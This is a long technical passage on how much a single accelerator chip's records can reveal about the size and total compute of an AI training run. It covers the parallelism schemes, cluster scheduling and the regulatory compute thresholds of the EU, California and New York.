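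The number of steps is a better clue. In each round of a ring, a chip receives and adds N − 1 times, then receives finished pieces N − 1 times. One could therefore work out the size of the ring from a full log of the communication kernel, even where the portions have a fixed size. Other methods need a different conversion. Goyal and colleagues also used "halving and doubling", in which machines exchange data in pairs and change partners after each step. This method sends the same number of bytes as a ring but takes only 2 × log₂(N) steps when N is a power of two. With their 32 servers, it took 10 steps instead of 62 and was three times as fast.

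Without such a log, an analyst might try to estimate the number of chips from timing. *TorchTitan* (2024), a description of PyTorch's training software, notes that the delay of these group operations grows in proportion to the number of participants. But distance also adds delay. In Meta's network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, according to Si and colleagues. A slow all-reduce could therefore involve many chips close together or fewer chips far apart.

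A chip might also infer the number of chips from the divisor used to average the gradients. All-reduce functions typically add numbers without averaging them, so the software has to divide somewhere. Goyal and colleagues recommend dividing each chip's loss by the size of the whole batch before the all-reduce. If a chip processes 32 images and divides by 8,192, the ratio is 256, the number of chips in their large run. With gradient accumulation, the same divisor can imply a different number of chips. If each chip processes four sets of 32 images before each all-reduce and divides every loss by 8,192, there are only 64 chips. Like the world size, the divisor comes from the host without proof.

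### Shards of a replica

A chip's memory can hold the clearest trace of the other chips in the run. In the arrangement described so far, every chip stores the same weights, which wastes space. Training also needs optimiser state, which is extra numbers that the gradient step keeps for each weight, such as running averages of past gradients. Typically, the weights and gradient take up 4 bytes per weight and the optimiser state another 12. *ZeRO* (2019), short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, introduced a way to divide this data among the chips. Without this division, a model with 7.5 billion weights needs 120 gigabytes on every chip. If 64 chips each keep 1/64 of the optimiser state, each chip needs 31.4 gigabytes.

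The most thorough version also divides the gradient and the weights, so each chip stores only 1/N of everything, or 1.9 gigabytes in this example. PyTorch's version is called Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), and the part of the weights that one chip holds is a shard. Just before the chips need a layer, they gather its shards from one another and rebuild it. After the backward pass, they add up the layer's gradients, and each chip receives only the part of the sum for its own shard. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) gives the traffic as 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. In a ring, that is 3(N − 1)/N × S, which again hardly changes once N is large.

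A chip in such a group holds its own shard permanently and the whole layer briefly, so it can compare their sizes to estimate the number of chips in the group, though the result may be only approximate. As Wang and colleagues describe, the current version of FSDP divides the rows of each weight matrix by the number of chips and rounds up. For a matrix with 8,192 rows, a shard of 9 rows fits any number of chips from 911 to 1,023, and a shard of 8 rows fits any number from 1,024 to 1,170. Beyond 8,192 chips, the shard size stays at one row, so this matrix can't distinguish between larger groups. Matrices with other dimensions can narrow the range.

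Developers often split the model within a small group of chips and replicate that group. *Pretraining Billion-scale Geospatial Foundational Models on Frontier* (2024) gives an example in which two servers each divide the model among 8 chips and then combine their gradients. Each shard is an eighth of the model, even though the run uses 16 chips. Adding a hundred more servers would not change the size of the shards.

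### Trees and switches that add

NCCL can also arrange the servers in a tree. Each chip at the bottom sends its gradient to a parent, which adds its own and passes the sum upwards. The root completes the total and sends it back down the same branches. A chip in the middle has one parent and at most a few children, however many servers the tree connects. It does not cut the gradient into N pieces or repeat a step N times. The tree gains about one level each time the number of servers doubles, but the only effect on a chip would be a longer wait.

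Within one server, NCCL's tree is a chain. *Snoopie* recorded less traffic on the first and last of the eight chips than on the six between them, so a chip's byte count in an all-reduce depends partly on its position in the chain.

Network switches can do all of the addition. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of computing inside networks, describes Nvidia's SHARP technology, which puts arithmetic circuits in the switches that connect servers. The switches intercept the packets of an all-reduce, add up the numbers and return only the result. A chip sends its gradient into the network and gets back a sum of the same size, so neither the number of bytes nor the list of partners depends on N.

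A related feature, NVLink SHARP, works in the switches that connect chips over Nvidia's fastest short-range links. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) explains that a chip issues an instruction to load a sum, and the switch forwards the request to all the participating chips. In a common arrangement, each of the N chips requests only its own Nth of the data, which would still reveal the size of the group. *SiFAR* (2026) avoids this for the small messages that chips exchange when they run a finished model. Every chip requests the entire sum, and the data it receives falls from N − 1 times the message size to the size of a single message.

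NCCL normally chooses among these methods automatically, based on the type and layout of the hardware. Nvidia's *Environment Variables*, part of the library's documentation, lists seven current options, and a developer can allow or exclude any of them with a setting. Hu and colleagues found that rings were faster for large messages and trees for small ones. The choice also depends on the manufacturer, since AMD's *RCCL environment variables* states that the company's equivalent library doesn't implement NVLink SHARP. An analyst would have to work out which method a chip was using before drawing any conclusion from its traffic.

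### One participant can represent many chips

Even an exact count of the participants in an all-reduce may differ from the number of chips, because one participant can contribute a number that already combines the work of several chips. The total is the same either way, since (a + b) + (c + d) equals a + b + c + d.

Goyal and colleagues relied on this property. The 8 chips in each server first added their gradients together. The servers then exchanged and added these sums, and each server passed the total to its own 8 chips. A log of the exchange between servers would give N = 32, and a log of the operations inside one server would give N = 8, although 256 chips were training. With the same design, the log from inside one server could be identical in a run with 256 servers and a run with 4,096. Those runs have as many chips as the two compared earlier, which fall on either side of the 10^26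 threshold.

In other layered designs, every chip takes part at both levels. Suppose 1,024 chips sit in 128 servers of 8. Within its server, each chip first helps to add up the gradients and keeps one eighth of the result. It then all-reduces that eighth with its 127 counterparts in the other servers, and finally the chips in each server share their eighths. With rings at every level, the traffic per chip is:

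7/8 × S + 2 × 127/128 × S/8 + 7/8 × S = 1.998 S

This is the same as for a single ring of 1,024 chips, but each chip sends only 268 times instead of 2,046. An analyst who knew the design could recover 8 and 128 from the logs and multiply them, but one who assumed a single ring would conclude from the 268 sends that there were 135 chips.

In NCCL, each of these groups of communicating chips is called a communicator, and the developer's program passes in the number of members when it creates one. According to Nvidia's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions*, a program can later look up that number, but the result covers only that communicator. A chip can belong to several at once. Nvidia's *Creating a Communicator* includes sample code that splits a communicator into two halves, each with its own count and its own numbering from zero. A chip can list the communicators it has joined,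 but the list leaves out any group it never joined, such as one that combines sums between servers for it.

The number of replicas can also change during a run. Meta's training system for 100,000 or more chips divides each copy of the model among a group of about 4,000 chips, and the groups combine their gradients once per step. Hardware fails often at that scale. When a machine breaks down, its whole group stops while the others continue, and a new group joins once engineers have replaced the faulty machines. No single value of N describes such a run, so its total compute has to be added up step by step, using the number of groups active at each step. Si and colleagues use a coordinator program to track those groups, and it communicates over a separate network channel.

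## Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism: one model divided among chips

At 16 bytes per weight, the weights, gradients and optimiser state of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6,500 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 81 H100 chips. Sharding spreads this data over many chips, but each chip still rebuilds every layer and does all the arithmetic for its own tokens. Developers of very large models usually divide the arithmetic too, so that several chips work on the same token. A chip's record may then omit the model's size as well as the number of replicas.

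### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices among a group of chips. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, introduced a simple way to do this for transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which compares tokens with one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

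Y = f(XA), then Z = YB

Here X is the input, with one row per token, A and B are the weight matrices, and f is the nonlinear function. In a group of two chips, the software splits A by columns into A₁ and A₂, and B by rows into B₁ and B₂. The first chip calculates f(XA₁)B₁ and the second calculates f(XA₂)B₂. Each result has the full size but contains only part of every sum, so the chips finish with an all-reduce:

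Z = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each column of A produces complete numbers, so a chip can apply f to them without waiting for the other chip. Splitting A by rows would give each chip only partial sums, and applying f before adding them would give the wrong answer. For example, if f turns negative numbers into zero and the two partial sums are 3 and −2, the correct result is f(3 − 2) = 1, but applying f first would give 3 + 0 = 3.

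In the 405-billion-weight model described in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each token is a list of 16,384 numbers, and the intermediate result in the feed-forward block has 53,248. Meta used tensor groups of eight chips, so each chip held 6,656 columns of the block's first matrix.

| Part of the feed-forward block | Whole layer | On one of eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per token | 16,384 numbers | 16,384 numbers |
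| First matrix | 16,384 × 53,248 | 16,384 × 6,656 |
| Intermediate result, per token | 53,248 numbers | 6,656 numbers |
| Second matrix | 53,248 × 16,384 | 6,656 × 16,384 |
| Output, per token | 16,384 numbers | 16,384 partial sums |

(The model's nonlinear function, SwiGLU, needs two matrices of the first shape, and the same split works for both.)

Shoeybi and colleagues divided the attention work by head, a unit that makes its own comparisons between tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads, or 16 on each of eight chips. Their design needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

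The chip's record shows the full width of 16,384, because every input and output of the block has that width, but none of the chip's matrices has the layer's full intermediate width of 53,248. A chip that held the whole of a narrower layer, with an intermediate width of 6,656, would multiply matrices of the same shape. Each multiplication would take about 218 million operations per token in both cases, although the wider layer needs eight times as many in total.

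The matrix's proportions can suggest whether it is a slice and how many chips share the whole. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intermediate width in many dense models is four times the model's width. In Llama 3.1 405B it is 3.25 times. An analyst who found a matrix of 16,384 by 6,656 would therefore suspect a slice, and would estimate a group of 8 chips if they assumed a ratio of 3.25, or about 10 if they assumed a ratio of 4.

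That clue has weakened as developers have moved to mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feed-forward block with many smaller networks called experts. A whole expert can be narrower than the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, represents each token with 7,168 numbers, and each of its experts has an intermediate width of 3,072. A matrix measuring 7,168 by 3,072 could therefore be either part of a whole expert or one eighth of a dense layer measuring 7,168 by 24,576.

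The all-reduce is better evidence of a split, since a chip that held the whole layer would have no partial results to combine. A log of the exchange may also give the size of the group. But that size usually reflects the layout of the hardware, so a tensor group of eight may show little more than that the server has eight chips. For a single text of 8,192 tokens, each all-reduce in Llama 3.1 405B combines about 268 megabytes per chip, and the chips must wait for the sum before they can continue. Engineers therefore tend to keep the group inside one server, where the links are fastest. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an earlier 65-billion-weight model, recommends this as a general rule.

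The developer's software does have the full dimensions. Fan and colleagues explain that Nvidia's implementation saves each shard with its position in the full matrix, so that engineers can later reload the model with a different split. Like the world size, this information comes from the host.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. Each chip (or each tensor group) holds a stage, usually a few consecutive layers, and the software cuts the batch into micro-batches so that different stages can work at the same time. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, which Meta divided among 16 pipeline positions. The first and last positions hold 7 layers each because they have other work to do, and the 14 in between hold 8 each.

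Suppose a micro-batch is one text of 8,192 tokens. The first stage converts each token to a list of 16,384 numbers, runs its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second stage. The other stages do the same until the last one computes the loss and starts the backward pass. It sends back a gradient that describes how the loss depends on the activations it received. The previous stage uses that gradient to calculate the gradient for its own weights and the one it sends to the stage before it. Each stage has to keep its activations from the forward pass until the matching gradient arrives. Once the backward pass is finished for all the micro-batches, every stage updates its weights.

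A chip in a middle stage of a pipeline exchanges data only with the stages before and after it. The activations and gradients have the same dimensions throughout the model, and the messages do not need to include the number of stages. With 8 layers per stage, a 4-stage pipeline trains a 32-layer model and a 16-stage pipeline trains a 128-layer model. A chip in the middle does the same arithmetic on a micro-batch in either pipeline, although the deeper model needs roughly four times as many operations per token.

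### Clues from the pipeline's schedule

The order of a chip's work can reveal more than the work itself. In one common schedule, which Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, describe, each stage runs a few forward passes and then alternates one forward pass with one backward pass. Engineers call this 1F1B. A micro-batch is "in flight" at a stage if the stage has finished its forward pass but not its backward pass. *Re-evaluating the Memory-balanced Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) gives the maximum number for each stage:

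micro-batches in flight = p − x

Here p is the number of stages in the pipeline and x is the number of stages before this one. A chip with 5 micro-batches in flight therefore has 4 stages after it. It could be in the 12th stage of 16 or the 28th of 32.

A chip in the first stage can reveal more than one in a later stage. It handles the raw tokens, so an analyst can recognise its position, and with x = 0 its count equals p. Its record can also reveal the model's depth. According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), a first stage that holds 1/p of the layers and keeps p micro-batches stores as many activations as one micro-batch would produce in the whole model. With 8 layers and 16 micro-batches in flight, the chip's record would point to a model of 128 layers.

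This inference depends on the schedule, and it fails under many schedules. In GPipe, an older schedule, every stage runs all its forward passes before any backward pass, so the number in flight equals the number of micro-batches in the batch, however many stages the pipeline has. Under 1F1B the count also can't exceed the number of micro-batches. With 4 micro-batches and 16 stages, the first 13 stages would all peak at 4. Meta modified its own schedule to allow fewer micro-batches than stages.

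Meta also used interleaving, which Narayanan and colleagues had introduced to reduce idle time. Each chip holds several groups of layers, such as layers 1–2 and layers 9–10, and a micro-batch passes through the chip once for each group. With 16 chips and two groups on each, the first chip stores 47% more activation data than under the simple schedule, according to the formula in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*.

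Other schedules even out memory between chips, because the simple one can fill the first stage's memory while later stages have room to spare. BPipe moves stored activations from early stages to late ones. With 16 stages, it limits every chip to 9 sets of activations, whereas the first would otherwise hold 16. *Pipeline Parallelism with Controllable Memory* (2024) presents V-shaped schedules, in which each chip holds one part from the first half of the model and one from the second. The designer can set the peak memory by changing the delays between passes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with another schedule, DualPipe, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists balanced memory among DualPipe's benefits.

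Idle time is another possible clue. Chips wait at the start of a batch for the first micro-batch to arrive and at the end for the last gradients. For m micro-batches, Narayanan and colleagues give the ratio of this idle time to working time as:

idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) ÷ m

A chip can count the micro-batches, m, and might measure its idle time. The ratio of pipeline idle time to computing time is (p − 1)/m, so these measurements would give the number of stages, p. *LLM360 K2* reports 4 stages and 34 micro-batches, so the ratio is 3/34, or 8.8%. With 5 stages it would be 11.8%, so an analyst trying to distinguish 4 stages from 5 would have to separate the waiting that the pipeline causes from all other delays to within a few percentage points. Interleaving also divides the ratio by the number of layer groups on each chip.

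### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small learned component called a router chooses which experts process each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts. The router gives each expert a score for the token and picks the top four. Only those four process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by numbers from the router. Another token may go to a different four, so a batch can use all 128.

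Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and receives the results. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in 8 servers. The router in each layer chooses from 256 experts, so each chip holds four per layer.

The number of weights a chip holds is a poor guide to how many operations it performs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The number of operations an expert performs depends on how many tokens the router sends it. Developers try to balance the load, but experts may still receive different numbers of tokens.

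Experts are a particular problem for proposals to limit training in hardware. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor beside each accelerator would check its work. They acknowledge in an appendix that such chips would have "no straightforward way of knowing" that a network is one expert in a larger system, so a limit on system size might not cover the whole system. They expect size limits to remain useful if regulators adjust them for this, because smaller experts should make the system perform worse.

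Their argument assumes that experts exchange little data with one another. Models like DeepSeek's don't fit this assumption because they have experts in nearly every layer, though it could hold for separate networks that a router connects only at the input. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each time a token visits an expert in the forward pass, the chips exchange 3 bytes for every number in the token's representation, and the expert performs 6,144 operations for every byte exchanged. A chip doing only this work at 4 × 10^14 operations per second would exchange about 65 gigabytes per second, so an analyst could hardly mistake it for a chip that trains a complete network alone.

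The router is an even clearer clue because it produces one score per expert, so a chip that runs it has a record of how many experts the layer contains. In Nvidia's implementation, every chip in the layer keeps a copy of the router's weights. If there are 256 scores and each chip holds four experts, the analyst can work out that 64 chips share the experts. But the scores would be the same whether the run had one such group or a hundred.

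### Context parallelism

Context parallelism divides a long text among chips. Each chip can run the feed-forward blocks on its own part because those blocks process every token separately. Attention compares tokens across the whole text, so the chips must exchange keys and values, the numbers attention uses to relate tokens to one another.

In the last part of pre-training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta lengthened the texts to up to 131,072 tokens and split each one among 16 chips. Each chip then handled 8,192 tokens of a text, as many as when the whole text was that long, so the matrices in the feed-forward block kept the same shape. The attention block changed because each chip gathered the keys and values for all 131,072 tokens. Dividing 131,072 by 8,192 gives the number of chips, 16. This version of context parallelism therefore leaves a fairly clear trace, but only of the chips that share one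 text.

### Multiplying the degrees

Developers combine these methods. Engineers call the number of parts in each split its degree, and *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for four of them:

chips = tensor degree × pipeline degree × context degree × data degree

*LLM360 K2* describes a small run without context parallelism, which used 8 × 4 × 15 = 480 chips. Expert parallelism usually doesn't add another factor to this product, because the chips that divide the experts among themselves also process different data. DeepSeek-V3 used 2,048 chips in 16 pipeline stages, with 128 chips per stage. Since 64 chips hold a full set of experts, each stage had two sets.

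Meta reported three configurations for pre-training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024:

| Chips | Tensor | Pipeline | Context | Data | Texts per data-parallel group, per step | Operations per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 64 | 32 | 4.3 × 10^14 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 128 | 16 | 4.0 × 10^14 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 3.8 × 10^14 |

Meta doubled the number of chips between the first two by doubling the data degree. Each chip could keep the same slices of the same layers and the same pipeline neighbours, but it processed half as many texts per step because Meta kept the batch at about 16 million tokens. Meta had also raised the batch size during the run, from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million, so a change in texts per step doesn't necessarily mean a change in the number of chips.

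The third configuration has as many chips as the second, but the data degree falls from 128 to 8 because context parallelism increases by a factor of 16. An analyst who knew only the data degree might conclude that the run had shrunk.

As with the shards in data parallelism, the amount of optimiser state in a chip's memory may be a better clue to the data degree. Each chip had about 3.2 billion of the model's weights, and Meta divided the optimiser state for those weights among the data-parallel chips. At 12 bytes per weight, a chip's share would have been about 0.6 gigabytes with a data degree of 64 and 0.3 gigabytes with 128. This method fails if the developer divides the optimiser state among only some of the replicas. For part of DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek limited the size of the group that shares the optimiser state and had any additional groups repeat the same calculation.

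Even with all the clues, most chips would lack one of the factors. In Meta's second configuration, complete logs might show a tensor group of 8 and a data-parallel group of 128, but a chip in a middle stage would still have no reliable way to find out that the pipeline has 16 stages. Multiplying one chip's operation count by the number of chips would also only approximate the total, because the chips do unequal work. For example, a chip in the first pipeline position runs 7 layers, while one in the middle runs 8.

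Meta planned 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the run, or about 2.3 × 10^21 per chip if spread evenly over 16,384 chips. At 4.0 × 10^14 operations per second, a chip would take about 67 days to finish its share.

### More recent configurations

The South Korean company SK Telecom began pre-training a model on 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips and moved to 1,536 after several days because training was slower than planned, according to its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The run took about 73 days in total. It used 16 pipeline stages, groups of 8 chips for the experts and no tensor parallelism. The number of stages stayed at 16, so the extra chips raised the data degree from 64 to 96. The batch grew proportionally less, from 16,384 texts to 18,432, so each pipeline's share fell from 256 texts per step to 192.

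Engineers also change the degrees of parallelism to improve speed. In a test on 64 servers, SK Telecom switched from 8 pipeline stages and expert groups of 32 to 16 stages and expert groups of 8. The rate per chip rose from 95 to 261 trillion operations per second. A chip can therefore perform almost three times as many operations in the same time, even though the number of chips hasn't changed.

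Nvidia's tests with a model of 2 trillion weights come closest to the hypothetical pair of runs with the same record. Fan and colleagues trained the model on 4,096, 8,192 and 12,288 chips. They kept the weight and expert groups the same size and gave each chip one text per step. To use more chips, they added only replicas. Each chip performed 1,079 trillion operations per second in the smallest test and 1,060 trillion in the largest, a difference of less than 2%. Over 100 days at these rates, the smallest test would perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the largest 1.13 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Traces of the difference would remain in the exchanges between replicas and in each chip's share of the optimiser state.

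The table lists what a chip's record contains and lacks under each method.

| Method | What the chip holds | What it exchanges | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large matrix in its layers | Partial results, which an all-reduce adds up | The full width of the layer, unless the communication log gives the group's size |
| Pipeline parallelism | One or more groups of layers | Activations and their gradients, with neighbouring stages | The number of earlier stages and, under many schedules, of later ones |
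| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a layer | Tokens and the experts' results | The number of other expert groups; for a separately trained expert, the rest of the system |
| Context parallelism | Part of each text, with the weights for its layers | Keys and values for attention | The number of chips working on other texts |

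## Several workloads on one cluster

Clusters usually run more than one workload, so an analyst who knew how many chips a job used and how the developer had divided the model among them could still get the run's total wrong. Over a year, the same chips may train several models, run thousands of small experiments and run finished models for customers. To calculate one model's training compute from a cluster's records, an analyst has to sort the work by the model it went into.

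### How a scheduler assigns chips

A scheduler is the program that shares out a cluster's chips. A user submits a job by specifying a command to run, the number of chips it needs and usually a time limit. The scheduler queues the job and starts it once enough chips are free and no more urgent job is waiting. When the job ends, its chips become available to other jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 7,399 jobs on one cluster, found that even jobs needing a single chip sometimes waited several days.

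The scheduler can also take chips away from a running job. *StickyInvoc* (2026) describes how low-priority jobs on many clusters use idle chips until the scheduler evicts them to make room for a more important job. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre where customers' requests come first and training jobs get the remaining chips. A chip there might serve requests during the day and train a model at night.

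Large jobs also lose chips to hardware faults. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) used data from Meta's research clusters to project that a job on 16,384 chips would fail every 1.8 hours on average, and one on 131,072 chips every 14 minutes. A 145-day run on 16,384 chips would therefore stop about 1,900 times. After a failure, the scheduler replaces the faulty machine, and the software reloads the latest checkpoint, a saved file of the weights and training state. The replacement chip has no record of the run before it joined.

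Some jobs need less than a whole chip, so several programs can take turns on one, or the operator can partition it. Nvidia's H100 can be split into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and arithmetic circuits. An operation count for the whole chip would then combine the work of up to seven users.

### From a chip to a job, and from a job to a run

When a chip changes jobs, there are traces of the change: its memory empties, a new program loads, and packets may start coming from different chips. But a new run and a restarted one can look much alike if both begin with the host loading existing weights and sending training kernels. A chip that kept a digital fingerprint of its last weights could detect if they were loaded again, but the scheduler might send them to another chip.

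The scheduler's database records which job and user had which chips, and when, but usually not which model the job involved. *OmniPilot* (2026) examined about 500,000 job records from Slurm, a widely used scheduler. The records included each job's utilisation and how it ended, but not the model or the number format. Only 903 jobs were recognisable as running something like vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The job scripts might have revealed more, but *OmniPilot* did not search them, for privacy reasons.

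Other researchers have had to rely on labels that users chose. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) sorted an academic cluster's jobs into training, serving and other categories by looking for keywords in their metadata. A keyword can suggest that a job trained something, but it can't establish that the job continued from weights an earlier job had saved. That information is in the developer's records, such as experiment logs and the settings that specify which checkpoint to load.

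### One run or ten

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 of the example chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 300 days, or 25.92 million seconds:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 25,920,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

If all this work goes into one model, it crosses the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. If the developer instead trains ten separate models of equal size, each takes about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, which is below that threshold but just above the EU's. With eleven equal runs, each takes 9.4 × 10^24 operations and falls below both. Every chip performs 1.04 × 10^22 operations in all three cases.

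The ten runs could take place side by side, on 1,000 chips each, in which case the exchanges between chips might reveal the smaller groups. They could also take place one after another, with all 10,000 chips training each model for 30 days. Each group would then be as large as in the single long run, and the best clue would be the weights returning to random values every 30 days.

Therefore, neither a chip's lifetime count nor the cluster's total gives the compute of a run. The cluster's total does limit how much the cluster can have contributed to any one model. In 280 days, these 10,000 chips would perform 9.7 × 10^25 operations, so a model could pass 10^26 only if other machines had also worked on it.

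A list of who owns which chips has the same limitation. An essay in the magazine Asterisk proposes a registry of advanced chips, but acknowledges that an owner could be using a large stock for many smaller projects. It therefore suggests that anyone with many chips should also register training runs in advance.

Sometimes the workloads belong to different companies. In a filing for its share listing, SpaceX stated that it was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre and had agreed to provide Anthropic with computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. An operation count for a whole site could therefore combine the work of competitors.

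### Many small jobs, a few large ones

In published job records, most jobs are small, but large jobs use most of the chip time. In each of the clusters that *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) examined, more than half of the jobs used a single chip, yet these accounted for only 3–12% of chip time. Jobs with eight or more chips were less than 10% of the total but used around 60% of the computing resources. On Meta's research clusters, over 90% of jobs needed less than one server and together used less than 10% of chip time.

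The imbalance was also large on a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of jobs but took 73.3% of chip time. An inspector who checked a random chip at a random moment when it was in use would therefore have about a 73% chance of finding one of these large jobs. A Bayes's rule calculation like the earlier one should take its starting odds from shares of chip time, because shares of jobs would make large runs seem far too rare.

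Chips doing similar work may also belong to separate runs. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) found batches of single-chip jobs with almost identical names on a cluster at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation. Users were training models repeatedly, for example to compare settings. Seven of the 11 frequent users interviewed said repetitive jobs made up more than half of their work. A hundred of these jobs are a hundred separate runs. Their chips may execute nearly the same kernels as the replicas in one data-parallel run, but the jobs never combine their gradients.

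### Experiments and final runs

The leading AI companies do not publish comparable job records, so outside analysts have used spending to estimate how much of their computing goes into released models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for OpenAI's 2024 spending. Press reports put that spending at $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total research and development spending. It estimated that the final runs, those that directly produced released models such as GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million.

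Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 ranged from 40,000 to 100,000 chips and from 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low figures gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the high ones gives 16.5 million, more than four times as many.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses these disclosures to make the same comparison. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and would be about 12% without that model's family. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

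These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations may differ. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of the chip time at 30% utilisation, and everything else takes 90% at 15%. Final runs would then account for 18% of the operations.

Anthropic has published some information about how it divides its compute, but not this split. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow. Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in one week of July, and AI-led research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

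If final runs account for a tenth of a developer's research operations, the developer could perform 10^27 operations in a year without training any model above 10^26. Its yearly total would therefore be a poor substitute for a count by model. A model's legally relevant total may also include some work outside the final run, such as producing synthetic data.

### Which operations count towards a model

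The EU guidelines count all computing that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The definition shared by California and New York covers later training, including reinforcement learning, but does not address most of the supporting work around a run. In the table, "probably" marks answers inferred from this general wording.

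| Work | What the chip does | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated for reinforcement learning | Forward passes | Probably counts | Probably counts, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Synthetic training data | Forward passes | Counts | Unclear |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Forward and backward passes | Counts towards the distilled model | Unclear |
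| Training that the developer later abandons | Forward and backward passes | Probably doesn't count | Unclear |
| Evaluations | Forward passes | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |

A chip's instructions normally show whether it is training a model or only running one, because only training has a backward pass. Telling the two apart from outside, by signs such as power consumption, is harder, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it would be difficult if a government were trying to hide the work. Even a perfect classifier would not determine which work counts toward the total, since some forward passes belong in it and some backward passes probably don't.

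In reinforcement learning, developers often use one group of chips to generate answers, called rollouts, and another to calculate gradients from them. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every rollout. If the developer generates four rollouts for each one used in training, generation accounts for 8 of every 14 operations, or 57%. Counting only the chips that perform backward passes would then miss more than half the total.

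Chips that generate rollouts do the same kind of arithmetic as chips that serve customers. Frequent weight updates are one clue that a chip is generating rollouts, since a model that serves customers may stay the same for weeks. This clue is missing when a finished model generates synthetic data. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a model of 100 billion weights takes about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The developer might train on that text the following year or never use it.

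Conversations with customers can become training data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log their workloads and record whether each piece of inference "feeds into training". Another company may also do the training. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. The chips that produced Claude's answers could not record how MiniMax would use them.

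In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Under the EU guidelines, the teacher's compute counts when deciding whether the student is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a teacher and 5 × 10^22 to distill it. The distillation alone is below the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, but adding the teacher's compute puts the student above it. If the student learns from stored text, the chips that train it never hold the teacher's weights, so their records contain no direct evidence of the teacher's compute.

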